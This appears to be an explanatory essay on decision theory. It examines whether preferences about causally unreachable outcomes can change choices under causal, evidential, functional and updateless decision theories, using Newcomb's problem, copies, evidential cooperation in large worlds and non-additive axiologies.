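# How preferences about causally unreachable outcomes affect choice under evidential and updateless decision theories

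## Caring about what one cannot affect, and four theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and values. Its textbook cases concern outcomes that the agent can bring about or prevent, but people also care about things they cannot affect. Suppose that Ines, an astronomer, wants people to fare well wherever they live. She believes that some of them live in galaxies beyond her cosmic horizon, the distance past which nothing that leaves Earth today can ever arrive, because the space in between expands too fast even for light to cross it. She would be glad to learn that those people flourish and sorry to learn that they suffer, but she can do nothing for them. Under causal decision theory, the theory that most philosophers prefer, her wish for them to fare well usually makes no difference to what she should do, but under its main rivals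 it can.

### The near region and the far region

The *near region* is the part of the world that an agent's acts can causally affect, and the *far region* is everything else. The far region includes remote galaxies, the past, and the decision of a prisoner in a sealed cell whom no message from Ines can reach in time.

The boundary marks the limit of what someone can influence, which can differ from the limit of what they can observe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gives an example in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008). Someone launches a ship at nearly the speed of light toward a distant supercluster. By the time the travelers have founded a colony there, the expansion of the universe will have accelerated too much for any message to get back, so nobody on Earth will ever learn how the colonists live. But the launch still determines whether the colonists exist.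 On launch day the colony is therefore in the near region, and an altruist has an ordinary causal reason to pay for the ship.

The boundary also moves. Some time after the colonists depart, a signal sent from Earth will no longer be able to catch up with them. From then on they belong to the far region of everyone who stayed behind, and those people can no longer affect the colonists' welfare, even though a wish for it decided the launch. Conversely, Ines can photograph galaxies whose old light is only now arriving, although nothing she sends today will reach them.

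Preferences about things nobody can ever check may seem even harder to justify than beliefs about them. Yudkowsky defends such beliefs with the example of a photon sent into empty space, which will eventually cross a horizon and be out of reach for good. Well-tested physical laws imply that the photon goes on existing, and believing that it vanishes at the horizon would require a further law for which there is no evidence. He also writes in *The Fabric of Real Things* that the claim that a ship continues to exist past the horizon is true, though untestable. Some readers of his 2008 essay objected that people who accept such claims and people who deny them expect the same experiences, and so have nothing to argue about. The example of a colony ship that will cross the horizon is a good reply, since they would disagree about whether to launch it. But this reply depends on the colony being within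 reach when the choice is made. It does not extend to people who have always lived beyond the horizon, at least not without an argument about how to choose.

### Separable values and invisible preferences

Let *n* stand for everything that happens in the near region, *f* for everything that happens in the far region, and *U* for the worth that the agent assigns to the whole. Her values are *separable* if the whole is worth the sum of its two parts, with no interaction between them:

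U(n, f) = u(n) + v(f)

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) makes a closely related assumption for agents in different parts of a very large universe. He notes that total utilitarians satisfy it, because they add up everyone's welfare and the sum can be split into a near part and a far part. Average utilitarians do not, because whether one more moderately happy person on Earth raises the average depends on how happy everyone else is, including people beyond the horizon.

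Separability differs from impartiality about place. *Universe-wide values* count an outcome the same wherever it occurs. An average utilitarian has universe-wide values that are not separable. Someone who cares only about Earth has separable values, since her *v* is zero everywhere, but they are not universe-wide. Ines is a total utilitarian, so her values are both separable and universe-wide.

A far preference *v* is *behaviorally invisible* if the agent would make the same choice from every set of options she might face with any other function in place of *v*, or with none, holding fixed her beliefs, her near values *u* and her rule of choice. Suppose Ines has a sister who shares her beliefs, near values and rule of choice but does not care about distant people. If *v* is invisible, someone who watched both of them make every choice of their lives could not tell which sister was which.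 If they differ on even one choice, the preference is visible. Because the definition holds the rule of choice fixed, whether a preference is invisible may depend on the agent's decision theory.

### Four rules for choosing

Under all four theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a probability. The theories differ in which probability they use.

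An agent who follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) uses the probability that an outcome *would* come about *if* she performed the act. With *a > o* for the statement "if I did *a*, then *o* would result", an act's expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ P(a > o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*. An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome, given that she performs the act:

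EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of *o* and *a* together, divided by the probability of *a*, so it is defined only for acts to which she gives a nonzero probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested the first formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Some later versions of CDT do without such "if" statements, but the versions agree in ordinary cases.

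Most of the time the two formulas agree. Studying raises a student's chance of passing and is also good evidence that she will pass. The formulas disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Gibbard and Harper described the first formula as measuring an act's efficacy and the second as measuring its value as news.

The other two theories are newer. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. If another person or machine runs the same procedure, she treats its act as varying with her decision.

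Wei Dai first stated *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In its usual form, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to acts. She follows the policy that looks best from her prior, the beliefs she held before she observed anything, so she still considers possibilities that her observations have ruled out.

### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

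The standard case for distinguishing CDT from EDT is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. Ines has two boxes in front of her. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. She may take only B or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she expected Ines to take only B, and left it empty if she expected Ines to take both.

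The second case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Ines and her copy sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares give this dilemma the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, so one table covers both. It shows Ines's payoffs, with dollars standing for units of worth.

| | B is full / the copy cooperates | B is empty / the copy defects |
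|---|---|---|
| **Ines takes only B / cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Ines takes both / defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose first that Ines follows CDT. The predictor has already acted, so nothing Ines does now would change the contents of B. Let *p* be the probability that B is full. Taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both. By the same reasoning, she defects against her copy.

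If she follows EDT, she evaluates each act using the probability that the box is full given that act. Given that she takes only B, it is full with probability 0.99, so the act is worth $990,000. Given that she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01, so the act is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes only B, and she cooperates with her copy. In these two problems, FDT and UDT lead to the same acts as EDT.

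The predictor does not need to be nearly that accurate. The *correlation strength* ρ is the probability that the other party does the favorable thing (fills the box, cooperates) given that Ines takes only B or cooperates, minus the probability that it does so given that she does not. For the 99% predictor, ρ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. EDT favors giving up the sure $1,000 whenever ρ × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000, which means ρ is above 0.001.

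People who take one box tend to leave with $1 million, while people who take two tend to leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrational people. Many of them grant that it would be wise to cultivate, well beforehand, a disposition to take one box, but deny that this makes it rational to give up $1,000 once the box is either full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the act she foresees, not to how the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. The dispute is still open, and in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favored two boxes and 31.2% favored one.

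### Evidence that is not an effect

The evidential argument does not require Ines to control her copy's hand from the next room, though it can seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, one should think heads more likely on the second. The first toss does not affect the second, but it is evidence about the bias, which influences both.

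In the copy's case, a shared way of reasoning plays the same role as the bias. Ines does not know what that reasoning will conclude until she decides. When she concludes that she should cooperate, she learns that the copy concludes the same. If a guard instead seized her hand and pressed the "cooperate" button with it, the copy would choose as before, and she would learn nothing about its choice from the button press. The copy's choice therefore does not count as an effect of hers, and the CDT formula effectively treats every act of hers as if the guard had forced it.

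The shared reasoning does not need a shared origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Anyone who sees the first display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that the second will display the same answer for that sum.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had called this style of reasoning *superrationality* in 1983. His players need not be copies of each other, but each is a good reasoner and knows that the others are too, so they all expect to reach the same answer to a symmetric problem. Either they all cooperate or they all defect, and they do better if they all cooperate, so they cooperate. A superrational player defects against an ordinary one, because the two can't be assumed to reach the same answer.

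The payoff table bears on Ines's wish because every entry in it is a sum: $1,000,000 if B is full, plus $1,000 if she takes A. The contents of B are in her far region, since the predictor acted yesterday, and neither option changes whether the million reaches her. Whether she takes A is up to her, so the payoffs have the separable form *u* + *v*. Under CDT, her preference about the million makes no difference to her choice, and she takes both boxes whether or not she cares about it. Under EDT, that preference decides her choice. If she stopped caring about the million, she would switch from one box to two, because her only reason to leave the $1,000 was what taking it would indicate about B. The same holds for the copy's cooperation.

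### Why there may be many copies

Ines may have many copies far away, even though she has none in the next room. Astronomers can see only the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us, and no measurement suggests that space ends there. On large scales its curvature is too small to distinguish from zero, and the simplest model of a space without curvature is infinite, though a large enough finite space would also look flat. Many versions of cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast, also imply a universe far larger than the visible part. A region of limited size and energy can hold only finitely many distinguishable arrangements of matter. So if space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains many people very like Ines who face very similar choices, nearly all of them too far away for her to observe. Treutlein, drawing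 on the physicist Max Tegmark, considers it probable that the universe is large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilizations with no causal contact. Nobody can check this directly; like the photon's survival, it is inferred from physical laws and from measurements made closer to us. Yudkowsky argues that the number of galaxies doesn't count against it, since the same equations describe one galaxy or a trillion. One of his readers objected that a complete description must also include the observer's location, which takes more information to specify in a larger universe. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) combined the premise of such a large universe with superrationality in a proposal now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

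### The question in exact form

For which combinations of decision theory, beliefs and values would deleting an agent's far preference change her choice from at least one set of options she could face? If her values are separable, deleting the far preference means removing *v*. Otherwise, it means scoring every possible world as though its far region were always in the same state.

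## Why these preferences drop out of causal reasoning, and when they do not

If an agent follows CDT and has separable values, deleting a far preference never changes its choices. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Working through it for values of every kind, separable or not, shows which assumption has to fail before the far region can affect a choice.

### Three parts of the worth of a world

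Write *near* and *far* for what happens in the two regions, which frees single letters for functions. Pick any state of the near region and any state of the far region as baselines, and call them near₀ and far₀. Then define

f(near) = U(near, far₀)

g(far) = U(near₀, far) − U(near₀, far₀)

h(near, far) = U(near, far) − f(near) − g(far)

so that

U(near, far) = f(near) + g(far) + h(near, far)

The function f gives the worth of each near state while the far region stays at its baseline. The function g is the bare far preference, or how much better or worse the whole gets when the far region changes and the near region stays fixed. The interaction, h, is the remainder. Any utility function can be split this way, so the split assumes nothing about what the agent values. Her values are separable exactly when h is zero everywhere, and f and g are then the *u* and *v* of the earlier formula, up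 to a constant.

Under CDT, she averages U using the probabilities of what would happen if she did *a*. Write E_a for that average. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

EU(a) = E_a[f] + E_a[g] + E_a[h]

The far region is by definition what she cannot affect. For each far state, the probability that it would obtain if she did *a* is therefore just the probability that it obtains. So E_a[g] is the same number for every act, and it disappears when she compares two of them:

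EU(a) − EU(b) = (E_a[f] − E_b[f]) + (E_a[h] − E_b[h])

Suppose Ines can give money to a clinic, which would add 10 units of welfare near her, or to a library, which would add 7. She thinks the total welfare of distant people is 1,000,000 with probability 0.3 and −1,000,000 with probability 0.7. Their expected welfare is −400,000 whatever she does, so the clinic scores −399,990 and the library −399,993. The clinic leads by 3, and it would still lead by 3 if she cared a thousand times as much about distant people or wished them ill.

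The interaction h need not cancel, because its value depends on both regions and her act changes one of them. Deleting the far preference by holding the far region at far₀ in every world leaves only f. Since g cancels under CDT, the deletion can change a choice only through h. Where h is not zero, a different near baseline would move part of U from g into h or back, so the line between the bare preference and the interaction depends partly on the choice of baseline, but the difference between two acts is the same on every baseline.

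### When the far region is full of other agents

The distant people in this example do nothing that depends on Ines. Suppose instead that the far region is full of agents making their own choices, some of which would serve her values. The cancellation still holds if she treats their choices as independent of hers. Treutlein proves this as Proposition 36 of his model of cooperation between distant agents.

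Each player in the model is a civilization in its own causally isolated part of the universe. A player's *type* consists of its values and its options for serving them or the values of others. The utility that a player of type *t* receives when a player of type *s* does *a* is u_{s,t}(a). Treutlein assumes that a player's total utility is the sum of the contributions from every player's act, and that these contributions depend only on the types, not on which player has them. He then looks for a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which every player knows its own type but not the others', chooses independently, and does what is best given how it expects the others to act.

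To find the expected utility of an act, a player of type *t* averages its total utility over everything that the others might be and might do. Its own contribution u_{t,t}(a) is the same in every one of those cases, and their probabilities add up to 1, so Treutlein can move that contribution outside the average:

EU(a) = u_{t,t}(a) + (expected contribution of all the other players)

The term in brackets contains only the types of the others, their acts, and the probabilities of both. As Treutlein puts it, this term "does not depend on" the player's own act. If the player does *a* in equilibrium, then *a* must be at least as good as any alternative *b*. Subtracting one expected utility from the other removes the bracketed term and leaves

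u_{t,t}(a) − u_{t,t}(b) ≥ 0

So in equilibrium every player does whatever best serves its own values in its own universe. This equilibrium is unique unless two acts tie for best. The player's own contribution corresponds to f and the other players' contribution to g, while h is zero because of additivity.

Treutlein's example has two types of player. A player can compromise, which yields 2 units for players of either type, or serve only its own values, which yields 3 units for its own type and none for the other. Every player thinks that any other player is equally likely to be of either type. Whatever the others do, a player reasoning causally compares 3 with 2 and serves its own values. With ten players, each expects 3 + 9 × 1.5 = 16.5 units if all of them serve their own values, and would get 2 + 9 × 2 = 20 if all of them compromised. More than four fifths of the 16.5 comes from the other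 players, and with a million players nearly all of the utility would, but each player's choice depends only on the one-unit difference between its own two options.

Followers of EDT get the same result if they believe that the choices are independent. Treutlein shows (in Proposition 31) that under independence, the probabilities conditional on one's own act equal the unconditional ones, so one's act provides no evidence about what the others do. Followers of CDT get this result even when they believe that the choices are correlated. Game theorists allow for correlated acts in the concept of *correlated equilibrium*, but they test such an equilibrium by asking whether one player would gain by deviating alone while everyone else acts as before. With additive values, the others' contribution is then the same whether or not the player deviates, so it cancels again.

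### When the worth of a near act depends on distant lives

An average utilitarian's value function has an interaction term. Suppose that Ines's colleague Tomas follows CDT and wants to maximize average welfare across the whole universe. He can add 10 people with welfare 4 to the near region, or add nobody. For simplicity, assume that the only other people are 1,000 distant ones, who either all have welfare 2 or all have welfare 8. The table shows the average in each case.

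| | Distant people live at 2 | Distant people live at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tomas adds nobody** | 2 | 8 |
| **Tomas adds ten people at 4** | 2.0198 | 7.9604 |

Adding the ten raises the average if the distant people live at 2 and lowers it if they live at 8. Tomas does not affect the distant people either way, but their level sets the average that the newcomers have to exceed.

With "adds nobody" and "live at 2" as the baselines, f is 0.0198 higher for adding ten people than for adding nobody. The bare far preference g is worth 6 if the distant people live at 8, whichever act Tomas chooses. The interaction h is −0.0594 if he adds ten people and the distant people live at 8, and zero in the other three cells. If *p* is his probability that they live at 8, adding the ten changes expected average welfare by 0.0198 − 0.0594*p*. He should add them if *p* is below one third and not if it is above.

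The far region reverses Tomas's ranking of two near acts entirely through h. His gladness that distant people live at 8 rather than 2 adds 6*p* to both options, so nobody could detect it by watching him choose. They could detect the interaction even before he chose, from what he would give up for information. At *p* = ½ he adds nobody, but if he first learned that the distant people live at 2, he would add the ten. He should therefore give up as much as ½ × 0.0198, or about 0.01 units of average welfare, for a telescope that would show him how they live. A total utilitarian would give up nothing, since no news about distant people could change her decision.

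Egalitarians who care about inequality across the universe also have an interaction term, since whether adding a person makes the distribution more equal depends on how well off everyone else is. Agents who are risk-averse about the total value of the world have one too.

### Large background populations

In Tomas's problem, 1,000 people were enough to reverse the ranking. The actual number of people and animals he cannot affect is enormous. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) asked how views like his behave as this *background population* grows. The background population for a given choice is all the lives that exist at the same levels of welfare whichever option the agent takes. It covers the far region and anyone within reach whom the choice does not affect.

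Let the background Z contain |Z| individuals with average welfare *c*. Adding a group X of |X| individuals, whose welfare sums to Tot(X), moves the overall average away from *c* by

(Tot(X) − c|X|) / (|X| + |Z|)

The numerator is the value of X according to *critical-level utilitarianism*, the view that adding a person makes the world better just when her welfare is above some fixed level, here *c*. When Z is huge, the denominator is almost the same for every group that the agent might add or change, so ranking the options by their average comes to the same thing as ranking them by the numerator. This is the substance of Tarsney and Thomas's first theorem. It also states how large the background has to be. Write V(X) for the numerator. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), an average utilitarian will prefer X to Y once

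|Z| > (|X| V(Y) − |Y| V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

One of their cases contrasts average with total utilitarians. Ten billion people exist, all at welfare 1. One option is to raise them all to 2, and another is to leave them as they are and create new people at welfare 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian prefers to raise the existing people, however many new people the alternative would create. If the alternative would create 100 billion people and the background has average welfare 0, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.3 billion background individuals, above which the average utilitarian prefers to create the new people, as the total utilitarian does. For example, with ten billion individuals in the background, raising the existing people yields an overall average of 1 and creating the new ones yields 1.33.

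The past alone supplies a far larger background than that. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 10¹¹ were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year for 66 million years. They regard all three figures as conservative. Some philosophers would count a mouse as much less than one individual. Weighting the animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons cuts the estimate to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. If small, short-lived animals make up most of the background, its average welfare is probably close to zero, and an average utilitarian will then choose much as a total utilitarian does.

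Where the whole future of humanity is at stake, past animals may be too few. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a civilization that spread through space could contain something like 10⁵² lives. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the universe as a whole is at least about 150 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should lie beyond our reach. They are much less confident in this claim than in the one about mammals, because nobody knows whether other life exists. If it does, nobody knows whether it fares well or badly, so the critical level could be almost anything.

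Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other non-additive views. Some philosophers hold that each additional life adds less value the more lives there are. Their view converges with critical-level utilitarianism when the background population is large. Many egalitarian views converge with *prioritarianism*, which adds up everyone's welfare but gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, which gives the *k*-th worst-off individual's welfare weight β^k for some β between 0 and 1, also converges with a separable view, but an extreme one that gives the worse off infinite priority. In a large background population, these weights shrink so fast that tiny benefits to the worse off often outweigh astronomical benefits to people who are only slightly better off.

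The far region still affects choice after convergence, because convergence holds for backgrounds with a given average, and that average becomes the critical level. If Tomas comes to believe that a vast distant population lives at 8 and not at 2, he will stop wanting to add people at 4, just as he would if the distant population were 1,000. With a larger background, he needs to know less about the far region, but he still needs to know its average.

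If he is unsure of the distant population's average, he also needs some idea of its size. Suppose he thinks it is equally likely to be 1,000 people at 8 or a million people at 2. Adding ten people at 4 would lower the average by 0.0396 in the small world and raise it by 0.00002 in the large one. He declines to add them, almost entirely because ten people would noticeably lower the average in the small world.

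### Ignoring the far region on purpose

Many people find it absurd that the welfare of ancient Egyptians, say, should bear on what anyone does today. An average utilitarian could avoid this by averaging only over the individuals in her causal future. Tarsney and Thomas call this a *causal domain restriction* and raise three objections to it.

Their first objection to counting only the causal future is that this abandons the attractive idea behind consequentialism, that we have reason to make the world better. It is harder to say why an agent should improve the average in her own future if doing so makes the world as a whole worse. They also point out that there are large background populations even within the causal future. For example, the wild animals that will live over the next century include at least 10¹² mammals, and most choices have little effect on how many of these animals will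 live at each level of welfare.

The remaining objection is that agents who share this theory can needlessly work against each other. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same values and perfect information. Ana first creates either one person at welfare 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will live after he chooses. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ana picks the person at 0, Ben ignores that life because it is in his past, and he picks the single person at 6. The average from Ana's position is then 3. If she picks the person at −1, Ben has to include that life in his average, so he does better with the three people at 5, and the average is 3.5 from both positions. Ana therefore picks the person at −1, even though both of them would prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 from Ana's position and 5 from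 Ben's.

A total utilitarian would never face this problem. For her the restriction changes nothing, because the lives it excludes had already canceled.

### Not knowing which side of the boundary one is on

The agents so far have known where they are, but in Newcomb's problem Ines may not. A predictor as good as hers might work by simulating her in detail, and the simulated Ines would see two boxes and deliberate in the same way. If Ines cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, she cannot tell whether the contents of box B are in her far region. They are in the original's far region but in the simulation's near region, because the simulation's choice will determine whether the predictor fills the box.

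Several writers, among them the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005, have suggested that a follower of CDT could take one box for this reason. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, set out the arithmetic. Ines gives probability ½ to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the original to find $1,000,000. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. On balance, taking one box is better by

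½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Taking one box is the better choice as long as her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, which is much less than ½.

The argument works only if the simulation cares about the original's money. Cooper and colleagues ensure this by defining utility over the final outcome, which is the same whether the original or the simulated Ines is choosing. An agent who cared only about what she herself would go on to receive would take both boxes, because as the simulation she would get nothing from the million, and as the original she would lose $1,000 by leaving a box behind. The CDT agent therefore takes only one box because she cares about money that someone else will receive if she is the simulation. This is consistent with the cancellation, which assumes that acts don't change the probabilities of the relevant outcomes. An agent who might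 be the simulation has to reject that assumption.

For a less accurate predictor, the probability that Ines is the simulation is disputed. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails she simulates Ines and fills the box if the simulation takes one box, and on heads she fills it at random, so she is right 75% of the time. Ines faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails. This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, without knowing which waking it is. "Halfers" hold that finding oneself in the situation is no evidence about the coin, which gives Ines a ¼ probability of being the simulation. "Thirders" give equal weight to each of the three places she might be, which makes it ⅓. On these payoffs the dispute does not affect the choice, since taking one box is better by $249,250 on the first figure and by about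 $332,667 on the second.

In the simulation argument, the CDT agent believes that she is influencing either the prediction or the act, but she does not know which. A follower of FDT would argue differently, because she treats her decision as settling both.

### What the simulation argument establishes

Most correlations between agents do not come from simulations, and Cooper and colleagues ask how much of the argument holds without them. They suggest that Ines should perhaps allow that she might *be* the prediction even if the predictor only reasons about her, since the prediction will match whatever she does. In their general model, other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy, which may include randomizing between acts, in ways that she already accepts. They look for beliefs about where she is that would lead her, by causal reasoning, to the *ex ante optimal policy*, the one she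 would have wanted to commit to before the problem began.

They count a policy as compatible with CDT if, for an agent who expects to follow it, no other act has higher causal expected utility. They prove that, given suitable beliefs about where she is, the compatible policies are exactly those for which a small shift toward any act would not, to a first approximation, raise ex ante expected utility. If the other parts of the world depend differentiably on hers, the optimal policy passes this test.

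Other policies can pass it too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that prevents new memories and has to choose twice. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

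1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in just this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then did what most of them did with probability ⅚ and the opposite with probability ⅙. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies are compatible with CDT. Dorothea can cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which is the ex ante optimum and worth about 2.19 to her; cooperate with probability of about 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst possible policy; or always defect, which is worth 2.08. Always defecting is compatible with CDT because a Dorothea who expects all the simulations to defect also expects them to outvote her. By cooperating, she would gain nothing if she is a simulation and lose 2 if she is not.

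Cooper and colleagues show that a follower of CDT can arrive at the policy that an evidential reasoner would have chosen in advance, but not that she must. Their result also depends on how uncertain she may be about which agent she is. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colors, each can look down and see which twin she is. An agent who thinks she could only be someone with exactly her observations will then assign no probability to being her twin, and she may defect again. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues let her assign some probability to being an agent who sees something different, which is a much stranger doubt than whether one is a perfect simulation.

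Cooper and colleagues prove that the method can fail altogether where the dependence jumps rather than varying smoothly. They require that if an exact copy of the agent may exist, she gives some probability to being that copy and thinks that her act there affects what the copy does. They also require that she gives zero probability to being in a situation that could not arise. In some problems with jumps, no beliefs that meet both conditions make the optimal policy compatible with CDT. Their results also assume that any agent who randomizes does so independently on each occasion, and they show that they cannot drop this assumption either.

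Cooper and colleagues judge policies as evidence, and the policy they try to recover is the best one by that standard. They leave open how the prediction comes to depend on the agent. Suppose the predictor never simulates Ines and reads her choice off her genes. Committing to one box at any time after her birth then has no effect on the prediction. The best policy to commit to is still to take both boxes if policies are judged by their effects, but to take one if they are judged as evidence. A CDT agent who gets the million by Cooper and colleagues' route has therefore already accepted that what she does bears on things she did not cause, and has recast that dependence as doubt about who she is.

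## How evidential reasoning lets distant outcomes change a choice

The bare far preference g cancels under CDT because the agent uses the same probabilities for far states whatever she does. Under EDT those probabilities can differ from one act to another. Write E[g | a] for the average of g given that she does *a*. If her values are separable, so that h is zero, the comparison becomes

EU(a) − EU(b) = (E[f | a] − E[f | b]) + (E[g | a] − E[g | b])

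The second bracket is zero if neither act is evidence about the far region. If one act is better news about that region than the other, the bracket is not zero, and the more she cares about the region, the larger it is.

Very weak evidence about distant outcomes can change a choice. When Ines chose between the clinic and the library, the clinic led by 3 units, and she thought that the total welfare of distant people was either 1,000,000 or −1,000,000. Suppose the probability of the higher figure is two in a million greater given that she chooses the library than given that she chooses the clinic. The two figures are 2,000,000 apart, so this difference adds 4 units to the library's expected value for her, which is more than the clinic's lead. Under EDT she should therefore choose the library. Her sister, who does not care about distant people, should still choose the clinic.

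### A rule for correlated agents

Ines's choice is more plausibly evidence about the choices of distant people who reason as she does than about whether distant galaxies are happy, which giving to a library does not normally indicate. Suppose an act would make her worse off by *c* and do *d* units of good for other people in her region. In the far region, N agents face the same choice in regions of their own, and the correlation strength between her choice and each of theirs is ρ. Given that she acts, the probability that each of them acts is higher by ρ, so the expected number who act is higher by Nρ. This is true however their choices relate to one another, because the expected number is the sum of the individual probabilities.

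Ines counts good done to others equally wherever it happens. If she ignores, for now, what acting costs the distant agents, the rules are:

CDT: act if d > c

EDT: act if d(1 + Nρ) > c

Let c = 50, d = 2, N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05. If Ines follows CDT, she compares 2 with 50 and does not act. If she follows EDT, she treats her act as evidence that an additional 50 distant agents will each do 2 units of good, so she compares 2 × 51 = 102 with 50 and acts. The two theories recommend different choices once ρ exceeds 0.024. Without her far preference, she would compare 2 with 50 under EDT as well and would not act, so under EDT the preference changes her choice.

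N should include only agents whose choices vary with hers. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that followers of CDT would not return the favor. A distant CDT agent would refuse to pay 50 for 2 whatever Ines did, so ρ is zero for that agent. If half of the thousand agents follow CDT, N falls to 500 and the evidential side of the comparison falls to 52, barely more than the cost.

### When the distant agents' costs count too

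Ines might also mind what acting costs the distant agents. Let *w* be the weight she gives to their costs relative to her own. For each additional distant agent who acts, she now counts d − wc instead of d, and under EDT she should act if

d − c + Nρ(d − wc) > 0

With the same numbers, the left side is 52 − 2,500w, so she should act only if w is below about 0.021. If she weights the distant agents' costs the same as her own (w = 1), acting is worse than not acting by 2,448.

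Ordinary partiality can produce this reversal, although a threshold this low may seem to require someone who cares about strangers' gains but hardly at all about their losses. Suppose that Ines weighs her own welfare 50 times as heavily as a stranger's, and that she loses one unit of welfare by acting. She counts that loss as 50 when it is hers and as 1 when it is a distant agent's, so w is 0.02, and acting comes out ahead by 2. Counted impartially, the act produces 2 units of good and a loss of 1. Under CDT, her partiality stops her from acting. Under EDT, she mostly weighs what strangers do, and she is impartial among them, so her partiality toward herself matters less as Nρ grows. If the loss exceeded the good on an impartial count, the far term would be negative, and no amount of correlation would make acting the better choice.

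### When correlation reorders nothing

An agent who is impartial throughout has w = 1, and her comparison reduces to (1 + Nρ)(d − c). Since 1 + Nρ is positive whenever ρ is positive, she acts exactly when d is greater than c, as she would under CDT.

The same holds with more than two options. Let x(a) be the worth of everything that *a* does in an agent's own region, including what it costs the agent. Suppose that the N distant agents share Ines's universe-wide, separable values and have the same options with the same local effects. Suppose also that each of them matches her choice with probability ρ and otherwise chooses independently of it. Then under EDT

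EU(a) − EU(b) = (1 + Nρ)(x(a) − x(b))

Correlation multiplies every difference between the options by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. With a thousand such agents and a ρ of 0.05, the clinic's lead over the library grows from 3 to 153. Ines has much more at stake than her sister, but both choose the clinic. If Ines only ever faced choices like this one, her far preference would never change what she chose, even under EDT.

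Likewise, in Treutlein's model of cooperation between civilizations, no trade is possible if every player is certain that all the others are of its own type. The action that best serves a player's values in its own universe also serves those values best when the others take it in theirs, so the players have nothing to exchange.

How much this limit matters depends on who the correlated agents are. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not. If that is right, much of the correlation Ines can count on may only magnify differences between her options that she already had reason to act on.

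The result also requires the correlation to be the same across the options. Suppose each of the thousand distant agents can be expected to do 0.01 units more good given that Ines chooses the library than given that she chooses the clinic. That adds 10 units to the library's side, which is more than the clinic's lead of 3. And if ρ is negative, the factor can be negative. At a ρ of −0.05 it is −49, and Ines should choose the library because doing so is evidence that others will choose the clinic. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, think that an agent should expect more correlated than anti-correlated agents unless she has a particular reason to think she is special.

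### What has to be added

If distant agents share the chooser's values, face the same problem, and make choices that are positively and uniformly correlated with the chooser's, the evidence an act gives about them always favors the act with the best local effects. A preference about distant outcomes can change the choice only if that evidence favors a different act.

Evidential reasoning can change a choice when the agent bears a private cost, as it did when Ines weighed her own welfare above a stranger's, or when a predictor is involved. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem held medicine for strangers instead of money for the agent, an entirely impartial follower of EDT would still take one box. Correlated agents with boxes of their own would increase the advantage of taking one box, but the advantage would exist without them.

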